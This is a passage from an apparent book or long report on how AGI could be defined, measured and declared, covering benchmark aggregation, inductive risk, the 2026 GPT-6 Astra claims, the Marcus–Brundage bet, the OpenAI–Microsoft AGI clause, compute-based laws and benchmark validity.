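Disagreement between voters can even make a consistent ranking impossible. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared models on accuracy, speed and answer length, counting shorter answers as better. On formal logic questions, the results for three models were as follows.

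| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so majority voting produces a cycle with no overall winner. Gordienko and colleagues tried different sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

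They also show a way around Arrow's theorem, which requires a rule that works for every possible pattern of rankings. Real measures often follow a simpler pattern. The models can be lined up, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Majority voting then gives a consistent order. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tested, this held for all 57 subjects. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't imply that a particular benchmark must fail, and an evaluator can check hers before relying on a vote.

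Where the pattern fails, she can still decide how much each measure matters to her. A logician who needs correct answers and doesn't mind waiting half a second would rank GPT-4 first, since it answered 65 per cent of the questions correctly and Qwen1.5 only 49 per cent. Her ranking would then depend on accuracy alone, making accuracy what Arrow called a dictator. That is objectionable in an election but sensible when one person is choosing a tool for her own work.

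## Declaring that a system qualifies: stakes, authority and required evidence

No set of tests covers everything that a definition of AGI requires, so even after combining the scores, an evaluator must decide whether they are strong enough evidence to declare that a system qualifies. She may declare that a system qualifies when it doesn't, or fail to recognize one that does. The evidence she should require depends on which mistake would do more harm.

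The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument about science in general in 1953. A manufacturer checking that a drug contains no lethal dose of some ingredient should demand stronger evidence than one checking a batch of belt buckles, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has judged that the evidence is sufficient. Rudner thought this judgement must consider how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes *inductive risk*.

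### The arithmetic of a declaration

Suppose the evaluator has fixed her definition and thinks that the system meets it with probability *p*. A false declaration would cost *F*, a missed one would cost *M*, and a correct decision costs nothing. If she declares, she expects to lose (1 − *p*)*F*. If she stays silent, she expects to lose *pM*. Declaring is the better choice when the first amount is smaller, which means when

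$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a false declaration does nine times as much harm as a missed one, an evaluator should declare that a system qualifies only if the probability *p* that it does is above 0.9. If a missed declaration does nine times as much harm as a false one, the threshold is 0.1. The higher threshold might suit a hospital that would dismiss its night doctors after the declaration, and the lower one might suit a safety agency that would only start extra inspections. If *p* is 0.6, the agency should declare that the system qualifies and the hospital should not, even though they agree about the definition, the test results and the probability.

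They could also run another test. The hospital expects to lose 0.6 by staying silent, so a perfect test is worth up to 0.6 to it. The agency expects to lose 0.4 by declaring, so the test is worth up to 0.4 to it. For someone who would lose 5 from either mistake, the bar is 0.5. The test is worth 2 to that person, because a probability of 0.6 leaves them much less sure what to do.

The formula doesn't determine whose losses to count. If a company announces AGI too early and its customers sack people they turn out to need, the customers and their staff bear most of the losses. An evaluator who counts only the company's losses will set a much lower bar than one who counts everybody's.

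In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to decisions that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists examined liver slides from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes regulators less likely to leave a dangerous chemical unregulated, but more likely to restrict a harmless one. People who grade a machine's research plans also face borderline cases.

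Douglas also argued that values can affect how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. An investor who hopes that AGI has arrived may have a reason to act on a low probability, but the hope doesn't raise that probability.

### Reporting a probability instead

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who must act. The same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of safety would suit both uses. On this view, the evaluator should publish her figure of 0.6, and the hospital and the agency can each apply their own standard.

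Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.6, and that this could also be a mistake. His rejoinder is not very strong, because having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. Douglas's point is harder for Jeffrey to answer. The pathologist's probability depends on how somebody classified the slides, and people who read only the final figure can't undo those decisions.

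Jeffrey's advice still suits AGI fairly well, since different users rarely need to act on one shared verdict. But a probability has to be attached to a definite claim. An evaluator could give a 60 per cent chance that a system outperforms professionals at most paid work, and further tests could support or undermine that estimate. She might also be 90 per cent sure that the system meets a lax definition of AGI and 5 per cent sure that it meets a strict one. To publish a single figure as the chance that it is AGI, she would have to choose between the definitions, and testing the system can't settle that choice.

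### Two announcements

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everybody would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it hadn't happened like that. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

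Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", and notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold for the evidence. Without a definition, no one can estimate *p* and compare it with their own threshold.

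Six months earlier, in March, Huang had described AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*) and said that it had already been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*). If AGI existed in March, a model released in September can't have brought it about, so either his standard had changed or the second announcement was meant to congratulate OpenAI. The financial analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could theoretically build such a company, but that this remains hypothetical until one person with a model, or an agent alone, has done so.

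No public authority had to agree with either man, and neither American nor European oversight of new models would certify one as AGI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the American government's review is voluntary and that the government disclaims any power to clear models for release, while Europe has no check before release.

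### What anyone had tested

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which is associated with an AGI conference and journal, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It found no generally accepted test of AGI. Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests the use of business software.

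The AGI Society had no results from Astra for some of the oldest proposals, and its entries for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it produces something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. The verdict therefore depends partly on what the observers know, as it does in Turing's remark about finding out "the rules of its behaviour".

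| Standard | Evidence about Astra | Position |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games | 62.7% in the standard harness, 99.9% in the provider's | Met in one harness, though ARC Prize doesn't treat this as proof of AGI |
| Turing's imitation game | Results from earlier GPT models | No direct test in the AGI Society's review |
| Lovelace Test | Results from earlier GPT models | No direct test in the AGI Society's review |
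| Huang's billion-dollar company | No such company | No test |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No attempt by the day of the launch | No test |
| The work of Epoch AI's own staff | A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short on every task in November | Failed |

OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem two days after Huang's post, but the AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof and that Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. The proof shows what OpenAI can build, but only that conversion shows what Astra can do. The economist Basil Halperin, who denies in Roytburg's article that AGI has arrived, makes the opposite mistake by citing his trouble with GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor. He described asking it to move his old playlists to another music service and having to supervise it for three hours.

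Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes the researcher Toby Walsh, who thinks the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test of AGI. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson objects that people moved "far too quickly" from results on particular tests to announcing an era. Her objection is a fair response to Huang's unqualified statement, but Brockman's statement is harder to refute because he mainly said what he believed and what most people would come to think.

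The advisory firm Forrester did name a standard in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which applies a forecast in which AGI comes in four stages and concludes that the first has begun. At that stage, a system works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", carries out related tasks over several days, and recognises gaps in its knowledge without reliably filling them. This standard can at least be checked, but a closely supervised system confined to one domain lacks the breadth that most definitions require and the autonomy that OpenAI's charter requires. A reader who saw only the headline would probably assume that Forrester and OpenAI meant the same thing by AGI.

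### Ten tasks and a bet

The fullest standard in the September argument was nearly two years old. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms of a bet. Gary Marcus is a well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

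1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it without spoilers.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
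7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that a panel of judges acceptable to both would decide their bet. A task counts if a system could do it with reasonable resources, such as a million dollars' worth of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. The systems may be adapted somewhat to each task, but ten unrelated systems would not qualify. Marcus and Brundage left out Marcus's earlier proposal of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely.

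Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert and four are at the limit of what the best humans can do. A machine that matched ordinary adults and experts would pass six, which is too few to qualify. The last four tasks seem to be the hardest, since the list seems to run from easy to hard. A machine that did the first six and also converted proofs would still need a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. One reader commented under the bet that such feats verge on superintelligence, which is a reasonable point because most people who win one of these prizes never win another of the three.

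On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) responded to Brockman in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* by asking how Astra would do on the ten tasks. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Marcus is a party to the bet on these tasks, which the judges have yet to settle. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof a few days later was a strong sign of progress on the tenth task, but Marcus and Brundage suggest a stricter test, in which the machine would have to convert the proofs in all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

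Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks in their test would be *strong evidence* of generality, but not that a machine with fewer successes lacks it. A failure therefore wouldn't refute an announcement of AGI. ARC Prize, by contrast, uses its games only to rule machines out. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, takes a well-educated adult as its standard, and such a person would almost certainly fail the ten-task test.

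The bet's stakes fit the formula for declarations. Both men will donate whatever happens, Brundage $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, but the loser's money goes to a charity the winner chooses. Each therefore risks only the choice of charity. If Brundage cares about that choice in proportion to the money, he should accept the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91 per cent. Huang made no comparable commitment in his post.

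### What each party had at stake

Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived in reply to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. Crusoe's head had called the town "the birthplace of AGI" while his company was raising about $3 billion. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly did, but The Next Web notes that this does not make his claim false.

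A speaker's interest in the outcome affects how strongly their statement counts as evidence. Suppose that Huang would have announced AGI with a probability of 0.9 if Astra qualified and 0.8 if it didn't. Someone who initially put the chance that Astra qualified at 50 per cent should then raise it to about 53. The announcement is very weak evidence that Astra qualifies, but it isn't evidence against it. People on the other side have interests too, and their arguments deserve checking like anyone else's. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic and a bet to win, and a benchmark maker that declared the search for AGI over would find it harder to justify its next benchmark.

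Statements that go against a speaker's interest are better evidence of what the speaker believes. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common. A company that wants to sell a model gains little from such an essay, so it is fairly good evidence that Pachocki thinks the technology is powerful and hard to control, but it is not evidence that he would call the technology AGI.

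Market prices might be a less biased test, because traders lose money when they are wrong. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell by 2 per cent, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15 per cent. Halperin told Roytburg that share prices mix too many influences to be useful, and recommended watching real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. His rule of thumb is that real rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected economic growth. Real rates hardly moved in response to Astra, and a study that he cites found that long-term yields on US government bonds had fallen slightly around major releases. But traders are betting on growth, and a machine could match the median adult at most mental tasks and still add little to growth for years if it was expensive or firms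 were slow to adopt it.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a declaration of AGI could have ended Microsoft's valuable commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, because those rights were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the terms from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, and a court could not easily have applied it.

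In 2024 Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who had founded a rival company, sued in California and asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit before any judge ruled on it.

In December 2024, The Information reported a more exact definition from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in all. This makes little sense as a definition of intelligence, since a dull advertising system might make $100 billion and a brilliant machine might not if competitors sold something similar at cost. It is sensible as a contract term, because the early investors would keep their access until the technology could earn what OpenAI had promised them. Accountants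 could also apply it without deciding what intelligence is, though they would still have to estimate what a system *could* earn.

The reported threshold also addressed a conflict over errors in timing. Declaring too early that a system qualified would have hurt Microsoft and freed OpenAI from an obligation, while declaring it too late would have helped Microsoft and kept OpenAI bound. The companies therefore had reason to want different standards of evidence, even if they agreed about what the system could do.

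In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI, which stood to gain from a declaration, no longer had the final decision, and the 2030 date limited how much it could lose if the panel was slow. The panel would still have to apply a definition that the two companies wrote for their own purposes. In February 2026 they said that this contractual definition was unchanged, but they didn't publish it.

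The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* announced new terms. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032, and OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Willison reads this phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reaches the same conclusion. When Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, his words apparently had no effect on Microsoft's licence. A year earlier, a formal declaration might have started a dispute over billions of dollars. The new terms had lowered the financial stakes of saying that AGI had arrived, though nothing about AGI itself had changed.

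### Laws that define general intelligence, and laws that count operations

Legislators face the same difficulty as the two companies, and most have also solved it by relying on something they can measure. Some recent legal texts, however, describe ability in words.

| Legal text | What it defines | How |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | "Significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks |
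| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Frontier model | A general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Large frontier developer | Trains frontier models and has annual revenue above $500 million |
| US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, 2025 | Artificial superintelligence | Long autonomous operation, human performance or better in most domains, and potential to modify itself in ways that escape control |

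The EU's phrase "significant generality" is as vague as many terms in the debate about AGI, but in 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that let developers apply it without a theory of intelligence. As a rough guide, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs

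$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 6 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. The EU would presume that this model carries systemic risk, while California wouldn't count it as a frontier model. Two engineers with opposite views about AGI would get the same figure from the training records.

Legislators still make a value judgment when they choose the computing threshold. A low threshold burdens developers of harmless models, and a high one misses some dangerous models, so legislators face Rudner's question of how serious each mistake would be. The EU reduces the harm from both errors by letting developers argue that a model above the threshold is safe, and by letting the Commission designate models below it. California's revenue test spares small firms the heaviest paperwork, although a small firm's model could be as dangerous as a large one's. Computing power is also an imperfect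 sign of ability, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same number of operations.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a machine counts as superintelligent if it can merely "match or exceed" human performance in most domains. Morris and colleagues set a higher bar, and Genewein and colleagues a much higher one. The low bar makes sense in a bill about loss of control, because a machine needn't be far cleverer than people to be hard to stop. The definition also doesn't require the machine's goals to be good, so it would cover the paperclip maximiser. But the bill's testing requirements apply to "advanced" systems, which it defines by a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, so a developer would have to submit such a system for testing even if no one had decided whether it was superintelligent.

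### Superintelligence as a brand

Some companies now use "superintelligence" in their own names or the names of their teams. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman later that year. These names describe a goal, and people can join such a team without believing that it has reached that goal.

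A product description comes closer to claiming that a system qualifies. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, meaning an assistant that uses detailed knowledge of its users to help them reach their own goals. An assistant could do this without outperforming anyone at physics, so his phrase has little to do with Bostrom's definition or the one in the Senate bill. The phrase is also legally safer because it is vague. American courts generally treat vague boasts in advertising as "puffery", which buyers aren't expected to rely on. A company that falsely said its assistant prepared tax returns more accurately than 99 per cent of accountants would face much more legal risk than one that called the same assistant superintelligent.

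## Writing a standard that states its values

Anyone can check the claim that a system prepares tax returns better than 99 per cent of accountants, because the claim names a task, a comparison group and a level. A standard for AGI or superintelligence can be just as checkable. Its users don't have to share its author's priorities, but they need to see them, and the author has to write them down before the results arrive.

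### Six steps

Anyone setting a standard can work through these steps in order. An auditor can ask the standard's author for the result of each step and note which ones the author can't supply.

1. Name the decision that the standard serves. "Is it AGI?" might stand for "Can we stop hiring junior analysts?" or "Does this system need extra inspections?" If nothing depends on the label, a list of scores will do.
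2. Choose the tasks and the comparison group before testing anything, and publish them with a date. If they turn out to be faulty, publish results under the old and new versions, so that readers can see how far the repair moved the score.
3. Give a reason for each weight, including equal weights. "This takes up 40 per cent of our staff's time" is a good reason, because somebody can look at the timesheets and disagree.
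4. Report every score, with the test conditions, the cost and the margin of error.
5. Recompute the verdict under rival weights and conditions, and say where it flips. The rivals should come from people likely to object, since an author working alone may pick alternatives that change nothing.
6. State which results would reverse the verdict, in either direction.

Tasks chosen early may look hard in January and be trivial by October, so a standard that commits to them also needs an expiry date or a rule for replacing old tasks.

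### Whether a test measures what its name says

An evaluator can follow all six steps and still use a test of "reasoning" that mostly measures memory, so construct validity needs separate checks. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow such checks from social scientists, who have spent decades measuring disputed concepts such as democracy.

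Wallach and colleagues separate four things: the everyday concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition of what to look for, the instruments used to find it, and the resulting measurements. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers pick some groups and some patterns of speech, such as comparing people to animals, and then ask annotators to count how often those patterns appear. A disabled person who has never trained a model can point out that the definition omits calling disabled people "inspirational", while an engineer can find a bug that leaves one of the counts out of the total. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the everyday word to the test, so only people who can read the test can argue about the definition.

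They list seven kinds of evidence about validity. The right-hand column applies each to a test of general intelligence.

| Kind of validity | Question | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | Show the tasks to nurses, teachers and engineers |
| Content | Does it cover what the definition covers, and only that? | Look for abilities in the definition that have no task |
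| Convergent | Does it agree with sound tests of the same thing? | Compare its ranking with that of another broad test |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from tests of other things? | Check that it isn't just measuring a model's size |
| Predictive | Does it forecast anything outside the test? | See whether high scorers pick up an unfamiliar job faster |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what people already know? | Check that adults outscore small children |
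| Consequential | What happens to people because of the test? | Find out what developers stop working on |

Kearns found that the dominant factor in benchmark scores mostly tracked model size. To correct for this, he built a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some allowance for measurement error, and the dominant factor disappeared. His estimates of ability also predicted scores on benchmarks he had held back more accurately than a rival method that makes no allowance for error. This is decent evidence that the estimates reflect more than model size.

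Most benchmark makers do much less. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of validity, and 16 per cent used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are rough because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. Using a contested definition is not a fault, but it makes the missing evidence of validity more important.

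Bean and colleagues show how a small choice in designing a benchmark can undermine the conclusions drawn from it. If a benchmark borrows questions from an exam that forbids calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that make the sums easy, so a good score is little evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers. They judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, though models did markedly worse on new, similar questions, probably because the originals were in their training data. They are more doubtful that it tests logical reasoning. A claim of AGI usually extrapolates much further, from a few dozen tests to everything people can do.

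An audit can go wrong as well. One common kind edits a benchmark's questions and watches the scores, which should move a lot when an edit changes the thing under test and hardly at all when it changes only the wording or layout. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, divide one movement by the other:

$$R = \frac{\text{change after substantive edits}}{\max(\text{change after cosmetic edits},\ 0.01)}$$

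The 0.01 prevents division by zero. Suppose substantive edits move the score by 0.3 and cosmetic ones by 0.1, so *R* is 3. If a bug stops the cosmetic edits from reaching the model, their effect falls to zero and *R* rises to 30, which makes the benchmark look excellent even though half the audit didn't run.

Li and colleagues found bugs of this sort in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. On two of them, the prompt that the scoring program used contained none of the relabelled answer options. Another program could read only 44 per cent of one model's answers on a benchmark and marked the rest wrong. They introduced a further bug while repairing the first, and nobody could have spotted any of these from the final numbers. No pairing of model and benchmark could have passed all six of their proposed checks, because they hadn't finished building two of them. Their study can't show how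 common such bugs are, but it gives auditors good reason to read some of the raw questions and answers before trusting a ratio.

### Checking the value judgements

An evaluator could try to keep values out of a measurement by using Ernest Nagel's distinction between appraising and characterising. The evaluator would report only that *if* AGI means matching a well-educated adult on ten abilities, this system falls short, and would leave others to decide whether AGI does mean that. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who examined the same move in research on well-being, thinks it only postpones the problem. Researchers can't study every such conditional claim, so someone must choose which ones to study, and later steps also involve value judgements, even in small details of procedure. She also thinks that researchers learn about values from facts. Psychologists who saw what institutions did to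 orphans had reason to count secure attachment as part of a child's well-being, and leaving every such question to philosophers would waste what those psychologists knew.

She is right that the conditional doesn't determine which standard to use. It is still worth writing, because even a reader who rejects the standard can learn from it exactly what the evaluator found.

Alexandrova worries that researchers may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may fail to notice that they hold a view at all. She proposes three rules in response: make the value assumptions explicit, check whether they are controversial, and consult the relevant parties if they are. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?* she writes that the field's legitimacy depends on openness, inclusion and attention to conflicts of value, not on getting well-being "right".

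For AGI, the second rule saves a lot of work. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values*, a critique of this approach, offers a usable test: a choice is value-laden if the evidence leaves it open and it has morally significant consequences. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit fails the second condition, and so does the choice to report a machine's score out of 1 or out of 100. But if a health ministry adopts a definition of AGI to decide which machines to buy for care homes, the choice to leave out lifting and washing meets both conditions. The ministry should consult carers and residents about that choice, but need not consult them about the scale.

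### One shared definition

One policy is to agree on a single definition, after scoring the candidates by explicit criteria. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* supplies the criteria. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, gives each definition a mark of high, partial or low on five questions:

- Could independent people run the test and agree on the result?
- Does the definition require breadth that nobody can adjust after seeing a system's scores?
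- Does it say whether the system must act on its own?
- Does it say exactly whom or what the system must match?
- Do old results stay comparable when somebody revises it?

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
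| "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| The ten abilities of *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A separate, unscored audit records who wrote a definition and who may revise it, who gains from a verdict and who certifies it, and whether outsiders can verify or appeal the verdict.

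Aguilera Briones then tests the familiar claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the first definition in the table could certify the claim. The charter's definition couldn't be applied without evidence about jobs, and the claim failed the other three. Aguilera Briones finds that the claim sounds plausible because it takes the well-educated adult from a definition that requires all-round ability, but requires only that systems outperform that adult at many tasks. The verdicts are out of date, since the evidence about learning new skills was a score of 24 per cent on puzzles from 2025 and leading models have since come close to full marks on ARC Prize's newer games, but the marks for the definitions don't depend on how capable the systems are.

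The marks don't show which definition is best, though. The top two have the same marks on every criterion but measure different things, so a machine could pass one and fail the other. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says independent scorers might not agree. The criteria suit a public yes-or-no verdict, but according to the paper, an early-warning definition should tolerate more false alarms.

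The best objection to any shared standard is that it can entrench its authors' priorities, because people stop noticing that a measure was a choice once organisations have built it into their work. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to the levels of driving automation published by a society of automotive engineers, which inspired "Levels of AGI". The engineers wanted clearer communication, but critics argue that the levels also promoted one future for transport, with steadily more automated cars, and made it look like a technical matter.

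Aguilera Briones shares this concern on behalf of countries that mostly use standards written elsewhere. Nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6 per cent of world output and receive about 1.12 per cent of global investment in AI. Aguilera Briones argues that a country can safely borrow a standard if it can audit it, contest it and refuse revisions. That answer is sound, but it requires expert staff, and the countries most likely to need them are least able to pay for them.

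### Widening who chooses

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart want more people to help define future forms of AI, especially those likely to suffer from it. They don't think publishing the value judgements is enough. They cite research on the UN climate panel's reports, where 89 per cent of government reviews of the summary for policymakers came from developed countries. A lay reader who learns that an emissions figure depends on an accounting method can seldom work out what another method would have shown. The three writers suggest elected representatives and citizens' assemblies (small groups of ordinary people who debate an issue) rather than a referendum on every detail.

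Wider participation can also make a standard more accurate. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe community forestry groups in India and Nepal that admitted one member per household and met when women were busy at home. Women were the main users of the forests, and excluding them made the groups less effective as well as less fair. Similarly, people who care for children or the elderly for a living would probably notice gaps in a test of general intelligence that a software engineer would miss.

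There is at least one working model. Alexandrova and Fabian developed a concept of thriving with people who had lived through financial hardship and Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity. According to *The Value of Researcher Reflexivity in the Coproduction of Public Policy*, the concept now informs the charity's internal processes and campaigns.

But Turn2us is one organisation with a common purpose, and AGI would affect nearly everyone. Consultation on that scale would be slow and expensive, and might never produce agreement. Suppose law firms want a standard about drafting and care homes one about lifting. A compromise that gives each half the weight would help neither decide what to buy. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* goes further and argues that the attempt to combine the benefits of numbers with legitimacy from stakeholders fails. Even supporters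 of participation expect trade-offs. LSE's *Measurement requires compromises* (2026) describes a study of economic inequality measures by Alessandra Basso and Alexandrova, which found that the demands on a measure conflict and called for case-by-case compromises.

These difficulties are much worse for a single worldwide definition than for a standard with a declared use. A hospital can set its own standard without getting law firms to agree. It can ask its nurses and patients what a machine must be able to do, leave the statistics to specialists, and finish within weeks.

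### Dropping AGI as a goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* would give up the search for a common target. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue there that talk of AGI makes six existing traps worse:

- People share a word and assume that they share a goal.
- Vague concepts make scientific claims hard to refute.
- Researchers present political or ethical choices as purely technical.
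- Luck and incentives select goals that have little merit.
- The promise of a general tool lets its makers put off deciding what it is for.
- Affected communities and other disciplines have no say.

They recommend specific goals, a variety of them, and more people to choose them.

The third trap, presumed neutrality, bears most on how to define intelligence. The example given is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Its choice of reference machine clearly meets only the first of the two conditions for a value-laden choice, that evidence doesn't force it. Nobody can calculate the score, and no school, court or employer acts on it, so it is hard to find anyone who gains or loses. *A Definition of AGI* is at more risk of the trap because a government could use its ten equal weights, but it avoids the trap by saying that other weights could be reasonable. The trap is therefore real but doesn't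 apply to every formal definition, and it can start to apply to a definition later, when somebody attaches money or legal duties to that definition.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that better definitions might be enough. They argue, however, that people embrace AGI because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the word now attracts hype however carefully researchers use it. The point about hype is persuasive after September 2026. But the unifying goal they offer to anyone who insists on one, "supporting and benefiting human beings", is at least as vague as AGI and even easier to use in advertising.

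A more practical objection is that laws and forecasts need a common name for broad capability. A government that regulated only named skills, such as writing legal briefs, would have to amend the law whenever a machine learned another. The objection doesn't affect the paper's main proposal, since people can stop *aiming* at AGI and still keep a word for broad ability, and legislators already manage with "general-purpose" and a count of training operations. Forecasters can also spell out what they mean, but their forecasts will still depend on the wording. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites expert surveys, from before the advances of 2026, that gave even odds by 2047 of unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers. The experts put the full automation of labour, which sounds almost the same, at 2116, 69 years later.

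### An audit of an invented claim

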